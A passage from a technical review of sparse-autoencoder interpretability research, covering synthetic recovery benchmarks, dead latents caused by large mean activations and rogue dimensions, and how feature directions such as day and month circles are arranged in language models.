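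Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. At a target L0 of 100, TopK had a mean best cosine of 0.825 and Matryoshka 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested plain TopK, but that doesn't explain the reversal for Matryoshka. The number of latents is probably part of the explanation. If each of 4,096 latents were an even mixture of four features, the mean best cosine would be about 0.5, so an SAE of the recommended width could hardly reach 0.825. Korznikov and colleagues must have used a much larger one. A ranking of architectures on a random dictionary therefore applies only to the combination of width, sparsity and training budget tested.

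### Replacing the encoder

ConSDL has no encoder network. For each activation, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the nonnegative coefficients that minimize the L1 loss, the same squared error plus penalty used to train an L1 SAE. The search algorithm, FISTA, repeatedly shifts the coefficients in the direction that reduces reconstruction error, subtracts a small fixed amount from each, and sets any negative result to zero. ConSDL then refits the sizes of the surviving coefficients without the penalty, updates the dictionary, and moves to the next batch. An extra loss term pushes apart latents that are active on the same input and point in very similar directions. That term should do little harm on a random dictionary in 768 dimensions, where few planted directions are similar, but it could do more harm on a dictionary with many similar directions.

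The gain comes from using accurate coefficients while the dictionary is still being learned. The test with a frozen decoder, which Choi and colleagues also ran on TopK SAEs, supports this. With 3,072 features, recomputing the coefficients raised their correlation with the true ones from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features, the dictionary had learned the wrong directions, so recomputing the coefficients left the correlation at 0.02.

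But per-sample coding alone is not enough for good recovery. Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also dropped the encoder and alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates. Choi and colleagues cite that work as further evidence that SAEs can miss known features in synthetic data, but report that its method's recovery fell severely as the dictionary grew. They could not get stable results when they tried to reproduce the method, so they left it out of their comparison.

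Their own ablation on Pythia-160M suggests what can go wrong. With sparse coding alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents died and explained variance was 0.69. Refitting the coefficients removed all the dead latents and raised explained variance to 0.92, but left about 3,200 near-duplicates. Adding the term that separates similar latents removed the near-duplicates. The ablation used real activations, so it does not prove that the same fault caused the failures Pacela and colleagues saw. At this size, the full method took about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE.

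Choi and colleagues had no planted directions to compare against on real activations, so they measured how closely separately trained dictionaries agreed. Across two vision models and two small language models, the average matched cosine was 0.84 for ConSDL, 0.82 for Matching Pursuit and 0.73 for TopK. In their synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the planted directions. But separate runs can agree on the wrong directions. With 3,072 features and moderately uneven firing rates, Matching Pursuit dictionaries from different runs had a matched cosine of 0.60 with one another and only 0.25 with the planted directions.

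### Random directions on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also put random directions in the SAE rather than in the data. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared each with versions that could learn less. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the latent directions stay at their random starting values. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine when a latent fires.

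The fully trained BatchTopK SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85, and the soft-frozen one reached 0.79. In a description test like the one Heap and colleagues used, predictions of when a latent fires were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. The soft-frozen SAE also did as well as the fully trained one (0.73 against 0.72) in a test that edits one fact in the model's activations while trying to leave others alone. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found real features.

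They argue that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature, because random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with it. This is true of close matches, but a latent that turns as far as the limit allows can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, so the constraint leaves room for partial learning. The fully frozen versions also lost more. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was statistically significantly better than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, and in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing.

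Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder directions either uniformly from the sphere or from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, which favours the directions in which the activations vary most. The BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B with uniform directions and 57% with matched ones, compared with 27% and 43% in Llama-3-8B. Uneven random directions therefore fit real activations better than even ones. This is a small piece of evidence about real geometry, although the difference could reflect how strongly the features fire as well as where they point.

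### Difficulties that random directions already bring

The next table sets the synthetic tests side by side. The nearest-neighbour cosines and the interference, $\sqrt{k/D}$, follow from the laws for random directions.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active features | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Interference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | ReLU with L1 almost complete |
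| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 768 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.28 | TopK 0.98 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.28 | TopK 0.18, ConSDL 0.98 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.21 | best F1 0.88 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal firing | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.45 | TopK 99.9%, BatchTopK 0.1% |
| Plascencia, no paired features | 256 | 64 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.35 | no full recovery |

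Crowding lowers recovery when the rest of the design stays fixed, as the benchmark's sweep over dimensions showed, but TopK still found nearly every feature in one of the two most crowded tests. A larger dictionary can ruin recovery even when the angles between features barely change, at least when the training data does not grow with it. The encoder can also compute the wrong coefficients from a good dictionary, and during training those coefficients can move the dictionary to the wrong directions.

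An experimenter who plants uneven directions will meet all of these difficulties too. A low score on such data is little evidence about the effect of geometry until the same SAE has run on a random dictionary with the same firing rates and the same numbers of features, dimensions and training samples. The effect of the geometry is the difference between the two scores.

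## Rogue dimensions and a large mean activation

Synthetic activations built from a random dictionary spread almost evenly over all directions, but the activations of language models do not. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between the activations of words taken at random from different sentences. An even spread would give an average of 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo, two other language models of the period, also had positive averages in every layer after the input. Ethayarajh called this anisotropy and pictured the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

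### The coordinates behind the cone

A narrow cone suggests that all the coordinates lean slightly the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy is the average of its term over many random pairs, here 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each of the four models.

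| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The cone comes from a handful of each model's 768 coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel named rogue dimensions. These coordinates lie far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word a single fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about 10%.

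If a coordinate equalled 180 on every token, it would add the same large amount to every cosine, and the differences between cosines would still come from the other coordinates. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and measured how well the new cosines tracked the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variance in the originals after the top coordinate was removed, but only 23% after the top three were removed. In layer 11 of BERT, they explained only 5% after a single coordinate was removed. So rogue dimensions can vary strongly between tokens as well as have a mean far from zero. This matters for SAEs because subtracting the mean removes only the constant offset, not the variation.

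When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the rogue dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most changed the models' predicted words.

### Recent language models

Averages as high as GPT-2's still occur in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 base models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. At the layer where each model mixes its languages most, the average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the models.

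Other measurements are much lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model, comparing only the last hidden state of each prompt. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives 0.47 for Mistral-7B and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5-7B. The two Mistral figures suggest that the choice of layer and token strongly affects the result. Models also differ in the size of their outliers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and OLMo were 30 to 40.

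Models with the same average cosine can also differ in how their activations spread around the mean, which affects SAEs. The average cosine is 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, and Qwen3-8B. Holmström and colleagues needed 3,477 principal components (perpendicular axes ordered by how much variance lies along them) to cover 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B, but only two in Qwen3-8B. Both models' activations lie far from the origin, but OPT's spread widely around their mean, while Qwen3's vary almost entirely within a plane.

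Highly anisotropic models can still perform well. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models, and they were also the best at carrying skills from English to other languages. Anisotropy is a problem for measurement, and some researchers now routinely remove the offset. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before computing every metric they report. Their predictions of how average activations change from layer to layer improved further when they left out the rogue dimensions.

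### Why a large mean silences latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated why identical SAEs ended up with almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead latents on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They found that most of the dead latents were dead before training began.

At that point the SAE's biases are zero and each encoder direction $w_i$ is a random unit vector. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation. The number that latent $i$ computes before the nonlinearity then splits into two parts:

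$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on the input's content. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 on every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate receives +10 on every input and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the content only if the latent is almost perpendicular to the mean.

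Outlier severity, written $\gamma$, measures how far the shift outweighs the signal. It is the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector $\sigma$ of per-coordinate standard deviations:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

The share of latents that start out dead follows from $\gamma$ in three steps:

1. By the law for random unit vectors, the shift is roughly normal across latents, with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{D}$. Across inputs, the signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{D}$.
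2. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal a latent receives is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues used, $C = 4.26$.
3. With a ReLU, a latent is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal cannot lift it above zero.

The share of latents with so negative a shift is

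$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions $D$ cancels out, because the shift and the signal shrink at the same rate as $D$ grows. Only the length of $\mu$ matters, so the effect is the same whether the offset is in one coordinate or spread over many.

In a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, a latent must also be among the $k$ largest on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts decide the ranking and nearly the same $k$ latents come top every time. A latent must then reach a bar set by the top $k$ shifts, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift. The same argument, with this bar in place of zero, gives

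$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The next table lists values calculated from both formulas for these settings, not published measurements.

| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | Equivalent average cosine | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | about 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 34% | 98% |
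| 15 | 0.996 | 39% | 98% |

The TopK column includes latents that the ReLU already silences. At $\gamma = 15$ only about 130 of the 8,192 latents ever fire, and 64 of those fire on any one input. The ReLU can kill at most 50% of latents, because half of random directions have a positive dot product with the mean. The share killed by TopK approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%, as $\gamma$ grows. The 3% at $\gamma = 1$ is unreliable, because the signals still change the ranking of the latents there. Simon and colleagues found the TopK formula accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3.

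The second column connects $\gamma$ to Ethayarajh's measure. If every activation is scaled to length 1, the average cosine $c$ between random pairs equals the squared length of the mean, and the variance is $1 - c$, so $\gamma = \sqrt{c/(1-c)}$. Simon and colleagues compute $\gamma$ for real models after LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of an activation's entries and puts all activations on the same scale. The conversion should therefore hold approximately. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.6 converts to a $\gamma$ of 1.2, but Simon and colleagues place GPT-2 below 1.

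### From planted data to real activations

To check the mechanism, Simon and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active on each input at coefficients of at least 0.5, and added a constant to a single coordinate. Varying only this constant moved $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50. The number of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the deaths by ReLU closely followed the formula. When they instead held the mean fixed and varied the spread, the death rates followed the same curves, so the ratio of mean to spread matters, not the size of the mean alone.

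They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes, again using untrained SAEs. The Spearman correlation between $\gamma$ and deaths, which compares how the two quantities rank the layers, was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. These correlations are strong given that no parameter was fitted to the data, but a rank correlation can be high even when the predicted percentages are wrong. In some layers of ESM3, a protein model, the ReLU formula predicted 5 to 15% too many deaths, because the signals had heavier tails than a normal distribution and a few extreme inputs revived latents that the formula predicted would be dead.

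The LayerNorm step was essential for some models. In the image model DINOv3-7B, the tokens' activation vectors differ greatly in length, which inflates $\sigma$ and makes the offset hard to detect. Without LayerNorm, layers with higher $\gamma$ had fewer dead latents (correlation −0.61).

Dead latents were mostly a milder problem in the language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead latents on every one of these models, although the SAEs had some before training. In each model's worst layer, the share of latents that TopK left dead at initialisation was 4% for Pythia-70M, 10% for Pythia-410M and 33% for GPT-2. It was 51% and 68% for the two versions of ModernBERT, a recent text encoder, and 75% or more for several protein and image models.

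The suite contains no Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, so it cannot show that language models in general are mild. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, which converts to a $\gamma$ of roughly 8 to 14, given the rounding. That would put the Qwen layers with this cosine near ESM3, whose middle layer has a $\gamma$ of about 8. The Llama model with an average cosine of 0.2 would have a $\gamma$ of only 0.5. These conversions assume that the cosines compare single tokens, because averaging over a sentence's tokens would raise them.

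### Slow recovery during training

An SAE has a bias that could learn the mean, so training should repair the damage, but it does so slowly. The speed depends on how a latent died. A dead latent gets no gradient from the main loss, so it can't fire until other parameters change.

In a planted test at $\gamma = 20$, latents dead by TopK came back within about 200,000 steps. The active latents first learned to reproduce the mean, then their outputs fell, which let others into the top $k$. Latents dead by ReLU came back only as the bias moved towards the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, those latents stayed dead for the whole run. The fall in outputs also killed some working latents by pushing them below zero.

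The bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps at $\gamma \leq 5$, but only about 90% after 2 million steps at $\gamma = 20$. At $\gamma \geq 30$ it reached 50 to 70% of the mean, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly partly because its gradient doesn't grow with the input. A latent's encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a tiny change in the weight has a large effect when the input contains a huge coordinate. The latents therefore learn the mean first, which shrinks the error that would otherwise push the bias toward it. With every other parameter frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in ordinary training it had reached only 87% after a million.

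Recovery thus depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. An early ESM3 layer and AlphaFold3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% dead latents, but the mean activation has a length of about 500 in the ESM3 layer and about 80,000 in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were still dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3.

The auxiliary loss that many SAEs use against dead latents doesn't speed up learning of the bias. At moderate $\gamma$ it helps by keeping latents active once they return. It does little at $\gamma \geq 30$, where most of the dead latents were dead from the start.

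### Subtracting the mean

Initialising the bias to the mean activation removes the shift from every latent at once and requires no extra computation afterwards. Simon and colleagues call this mean-centring. Bricken and colleagues already did this in 2023, but later SAE work has used it inconsistently.

On planted data at $\gamma = 40$, Simon and colleagues measured recovery of the directions as well as dead latents. At this $\gamma$ the constant coordinate must be about 125, while $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is about 3. The mean best cosine was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. The default SAE in these tests has 100 latents, and 100 random latents in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE had learned almost nothing about the planted directions. In a sweep over learning rates, the centred SAEs scored at least 0.98 across two orders of magnitude, with fewer than 6% of latents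 dead. Without centring, more than 84% died at every learning rate except the highest.

This is good evidence that an extreme offset can ruin recovery, but there is no such evidence for mild offsets, because the sweeps over $\gamma$ measured dead latents and not recovery of directions. At $\gamma = 5$, where the bias catches up early in training, an SAE might recover nearly all the directions.

For ESM3, Simon and colleagues used known biology in place of planted directions. They counted how many of 187 annotated protein concepts at least one latent detected with an F1 above 0.7. With 2,048 latents, centring raised the count from 61 to 100. An uncentred SAE with four times as many latents reached only 73.

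The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have extremely long activations. In one ModernBERT layer, 55% of latents were dead without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89%, because a small group of very long activations had pulled the mean away from typical activations. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, reduced it to zero.

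Centring did not eliminate dead latents in every layer. In Evo1, a genome model, it cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so the few latents aligned with them had the largest activations on every input even without an offset. In early layers of four protein and image models, 21 to 26% of latents stayed dead for the same reason. Whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, left no dead latents in any of these layers. None of the text models in the suite needed it. Qwen3-8B might, since two components cover 98% of its variance in the layer that Holmström and colleagues examined. However, they did not apply the LayerNorm step that Simon and colleagues use before assessing how concentrated the variance is.

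### The offset in existing benchmarks

Adding a constant bias $b$ to every synthetic activation makes the activations anisotropic but leaves the dictionary unchanged. The angles between planted directions stay the same, as does the nearest-neighbour cosine, and subtracting $b$ restores the original problem exactly. The directions were random throughout, so the low score at $\gamma = 40$ reflects a bad starting point for training. If the planted directions all shared a component, the activations would also have a large mean, but the directions would be closer together, and centring the activations would not separate them.

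Most planted tests have almost no offset. SynthSAEBench adds a bias of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28, which on its own gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.02. The true value is higher because the coefficients are never negative, so the most common features also contribute to the mean. With the published firing rates and coefficients of about 5, the mean activation should be 5 to 6 long, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.2. The ReLU formula then predicts no deaths, and an offset cannot explain the imperfect recovery that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

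SynthSAEBench takes its average activation length from a Pythia model, but its mean activation accounts for only about 4% of the average squared length. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports an average cosine of 0.8 between activations in a Pythia model, which would correspond to a share of about 80%.

An experimenter could raise $\gamma$ to 5 by lengthening the benchmark's bias from 0.5 to about 140. The direction of that offset doesn't affect the death formulas, but it probably affects training. Adam, the optimiser that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over the benchmark's 195,000 or so steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003 that falls to zero in the last third, one entry of the SAE's bias can move about 50. If the SAE's bias starts at zero, it can't reach an offset of 140 in a single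 coordinate. The benchmark's bias points in a random direction, so an offset of the same length would be about 5 in a typical coordinate, which the SAE's bias could reach in under 20,000 steps. A rogue dimension is therefore a harder test than a spread-out offset with the same $\gamma$.

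## How feature directions are arranged in language models

A mean offset shifts every activation but doesn't change the angles between feature directions. These angles are harder to study than the offset because researchers can't read a language model's feature directions directly from its weights. Instead, they examine the decoder directions of SAEs, which are far from random. Researchers still dispute how much of this arrangement comes from the model and how much from the SAE.

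### Splitting and clumping

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on one layer of a small language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and another on base64 strings that decode to readable text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting. It also happened with common words, and one of the larger SAEs had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts.

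Split latents point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues pooled the directions from the three dictionaries and plotted them with UMAP, which lays out high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic script latents. UMAP distorts distances, so you can see which latents are neighbours in the plot but not the angles between them.

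He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, measured one such clump. They started from a latent for events harmful to humanity in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then gathered 36 similar latents from three SAEs trained on the same layer. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and the like. The least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28, while the most similar pair among 32,768 random directions in the same 4,096 dimensions had a cosine of only 0.09. This is good evidence that clumps exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the 36 latents were selected for being closest to a chosen starting point. Some may also be the same latent learned again by a different SAE.

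The clumps changed how Bricken and colleagues thought about superposition. Their earlier picture, which they call isotropic superposition, came from experiments with tiny networks. In it, each feature is a single direction, and features repel one another because overlap causes interference, so the directions end up roughly evenly spaced. A random dictionary in several hundred dimensions fits this picture well because it has nearly the same average overlap as evenly spaced directions. In the alternative, which later papers call anisotropic superposition, related features sit close together in dense groups.

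Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features have similar directions because they often fire together and often have similar effects on the model's output. They suspect that the second cause matters more. The digit latent and the letter latent for base64 predict almost the same next tokens, except that a digit rarely follows a digit, because the tokeniser would have merged the two. Features that must produce nearly the same output need nearly the same neuron activity, and so nearly the same direction. On this view, the model's real features are packed even more tightly than the latents, and a small dictionary summarises them coarsely.

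### Days and months on circles

Some groups of latents have an internal order as well as small angles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension, such as concepts arranged in a circle, which needs two. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to fire on almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so an SAE tends to learn many latents around the circle, each covering a short stretch, with small angles between neighbours.

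Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosines between their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the model's representation of the day to a different day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that different day. The plane found through SAE latents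 also worked, though somewhat less well than one fitted directly to these prompts.

The circles also appear in the main principal components of Mistral's and Llama's activations on these prompts, which are computed without an SAE. The circular arrangement of days and months therefore comes from the models.

### Latents that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether the directions in a whole SAE dictionary are arranged differently from chance. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents they computed a phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They then sorted the latents into groups that tend to fire together, without using their directions. With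 two groups, one held the latents for code and mathematics and the other held those for English text. With three, the English latents split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for long scientific papers.

The groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes, occupy different regions of activation space. When the researchers sorted the latents again by the cosines between decoder directions, the agreement between the two sortings was 954 standard deviations higher than after they shuffled the cosine labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and it performed 74 standard deviations better than a classifier given random unit vectors.

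The classifier test uses random unit vectors as its baseline, so it rejects the hypothesis that the learned directions are a random dictionary. But with 16,000 latents, even a slight tendency can be many standard deviations from chance, so the test doesn't show that the difference is large. The lobes are also very broad, so a dictionary could divide neatly into code and English even if almost no latent had a close neighbour.

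Finer patterns were harder to find. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, such as "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman", and found mostly noise among decoder directions. In the activations for pairs of related words, parallelograms became clear only after the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning. In the model's first layer, the strongest of these directions corresponded to word length.

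They also measured the overall shape of the dictionary, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the decoder directions. In layer 12 the $r$-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as a power of its rank,

$$\lambda_r \propto r^{-0.47},$$

over the 100 largest. The exponent was −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. Li and colleagues compared the spectrum with that of an isotropic Gaussian, which spreads equally in every direction.

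With an exponent of −0.47, the first eigenvalue is about 8.7 times as large as the hundredth, and with an exponent of −0.25 it is about 3.2 times as large. For 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard law for the eigenvalues of random data, gives a ratio of only about 1.12.

A steep spectrum shows that the dictionary is stretched along some axes, but not whether its points form clumps. To detect clumps, Li and colleagues estimated how much lower the entropy of the points' distribution is than that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. They conclude that the middle layers are the most clustered, but they also describe this entropy gap as smaller there, which by their own definition means less clustering, so the result is hard to use. They leave open why any of the structure forms.

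### Does placement carry meaning?

A random dictionary can fairly represent a real one if the positions of feature directions are arbitrary apart from their overlap. In 2024 some interpretability researchers argued that the superposition hypothesis assumes this, and that the circles and clumps contradict it.

They argue that someone who fully understands an activation space should be able to describe it in words to another person, who could then build a space that works equally well. On the superposition account, the description would list the features, with the meaning of each and the inputs on which it fires, plus an instruction to assign them any nearly perpendicular directions. A copy built this way would contain features for Monday and Tuesday, but the seven days would no longer lie in order on a circle, and related features would no longer be neighbours. Mistral's answers depend on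 a day's position on the circle, so the copy would lose something the model uses. Sending the SAE's decoder matrix with the description would repair the copy, but it would not explain the arrangement, because the matrix is tens of millions of uninterpreted numbers.

A defender of superposition can add the correlations between features to the description. If these include the cosines between directions, the defender has conceded that placement matters, because the cosines fix the whole arrangement except for a rotation of the space. The neighbours of a latent are often related to it in meaning, which does not fit the other defence, that only the total interference on a feature matters, whichever features it comes from.

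Other replies questioned how widespread the structure is. To find the circles, the researchers inspected plots of 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral clusters by eye. One of them reported that most showed no obvious structure, and that in Mistral only the days and months were clearly interesting. On the team's score for features that need two dimensions, the GPT-2 circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters, so other clusters scored at least as well without an interpretation anyone could see. Engels and colleagues say that they may have failed to recognise some shapes, the shapes may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may be few shapes to find. Researchers also knew to look for circles from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and they had no such hint for other shapes.

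There may also be no dictionary of directions to find. Suppose the distance between two activations just reflects how different two sentences are in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would then lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. An SAE trained on these activations could find a "blue" latent and a "boat" latent and reconstruct the activations well, even though they weren't built by adding features together. Every planted test assumes that a dictionary exists.

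### Why training could pull related features together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference, which the isotropic picture treats as noise, can also be useful, and that a network exploiting it will place related features close together.

They trained small autoencoders on real text in a form where the features are known. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. The input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words occur in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network squeezes this list into $D$ dimensions, far fewer than 10,000, and then tries to restore it. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in the small space, and the same directions serve for squeezing and restoring. The restored value of word $i$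 is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal from the word itself, the sum is interference from the other words in the passage, and $b_i$ is a constant.

If words occurred rarely and independently, interference from other words would carry no information about whether word $i$ was present. The best approach would be to keep the overlaps between directions small and remove the remaining interference with a negative bias $b_i$ and the ReLU. But words in real text are not independent. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so when both appear, the overlap between their directions adds evidence for "Christmas".

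The mathematics is simplest without the ReLU. The best linear network with $D$ dimensions projects the data onto its top $D$ principal components. If the data varies along no more than $D$ axes, the projection loses nothing, so $\hat f_i = f_i$ and the interference must equal

$$(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, f_i.$$

When two words only ever appear together, the interference between them is a fixed fraction of the signal and always pushes the reconstruction in the right direction. If they are stored in a single dimension with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and both are present, each receives 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. A limited number of principal components covers much of the variation in real text, but not all of it. Prieto and colleagues therefore expect a mixture, in which interference between correlated words helps reconstruct them and the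 ReLU removes the remaining errors.

Letting related features overlap also requires smaller weights. If the network uses a ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights of $N$ features add up to about $N$. If it instead projects the features onto $D$ dimensions, so that related features overlap, the squared weights add up to exactly $D$. With 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 800, assuming in the first case that the network represents every word. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement.

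The experiments mostly match this reasoning. In a synthetic test with 12 features that had cyclic correlations, networks with fewer than six dimensions placed the features on a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them as opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference, and networks with 12 dimensions made them all perpendicular. On the Wikipedia data, the word directions in a network with 200 dimensions formed clear clusters by meaning (verbs, personal names, sports). The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Language models ordinarily have tight bottlenecks and are trained with weight decay.

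In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay in order on a circle. The same circle appeared in the raw word counts, because "January" occurs near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Words for the seasons lay beside the months they occur with.

The benefit of surrounding words is clearest for rarer words. The network barely restored "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when one of them was the only word in the input. In real passages, it explained more than half of the variance of each, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". At 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover only the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

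This is the best evidence that training by itself can produce clusters, because the word directions are the network's own weights, not SAE estimates. Language models may not do the same, because their features are not a list of words and they predict the next token instead of reconstructing their input. Prieto and colleagues also do not fully explain when overlap prevails over filtering, and their evidence for clusters of meaning is UMAP plots, not measured angles.

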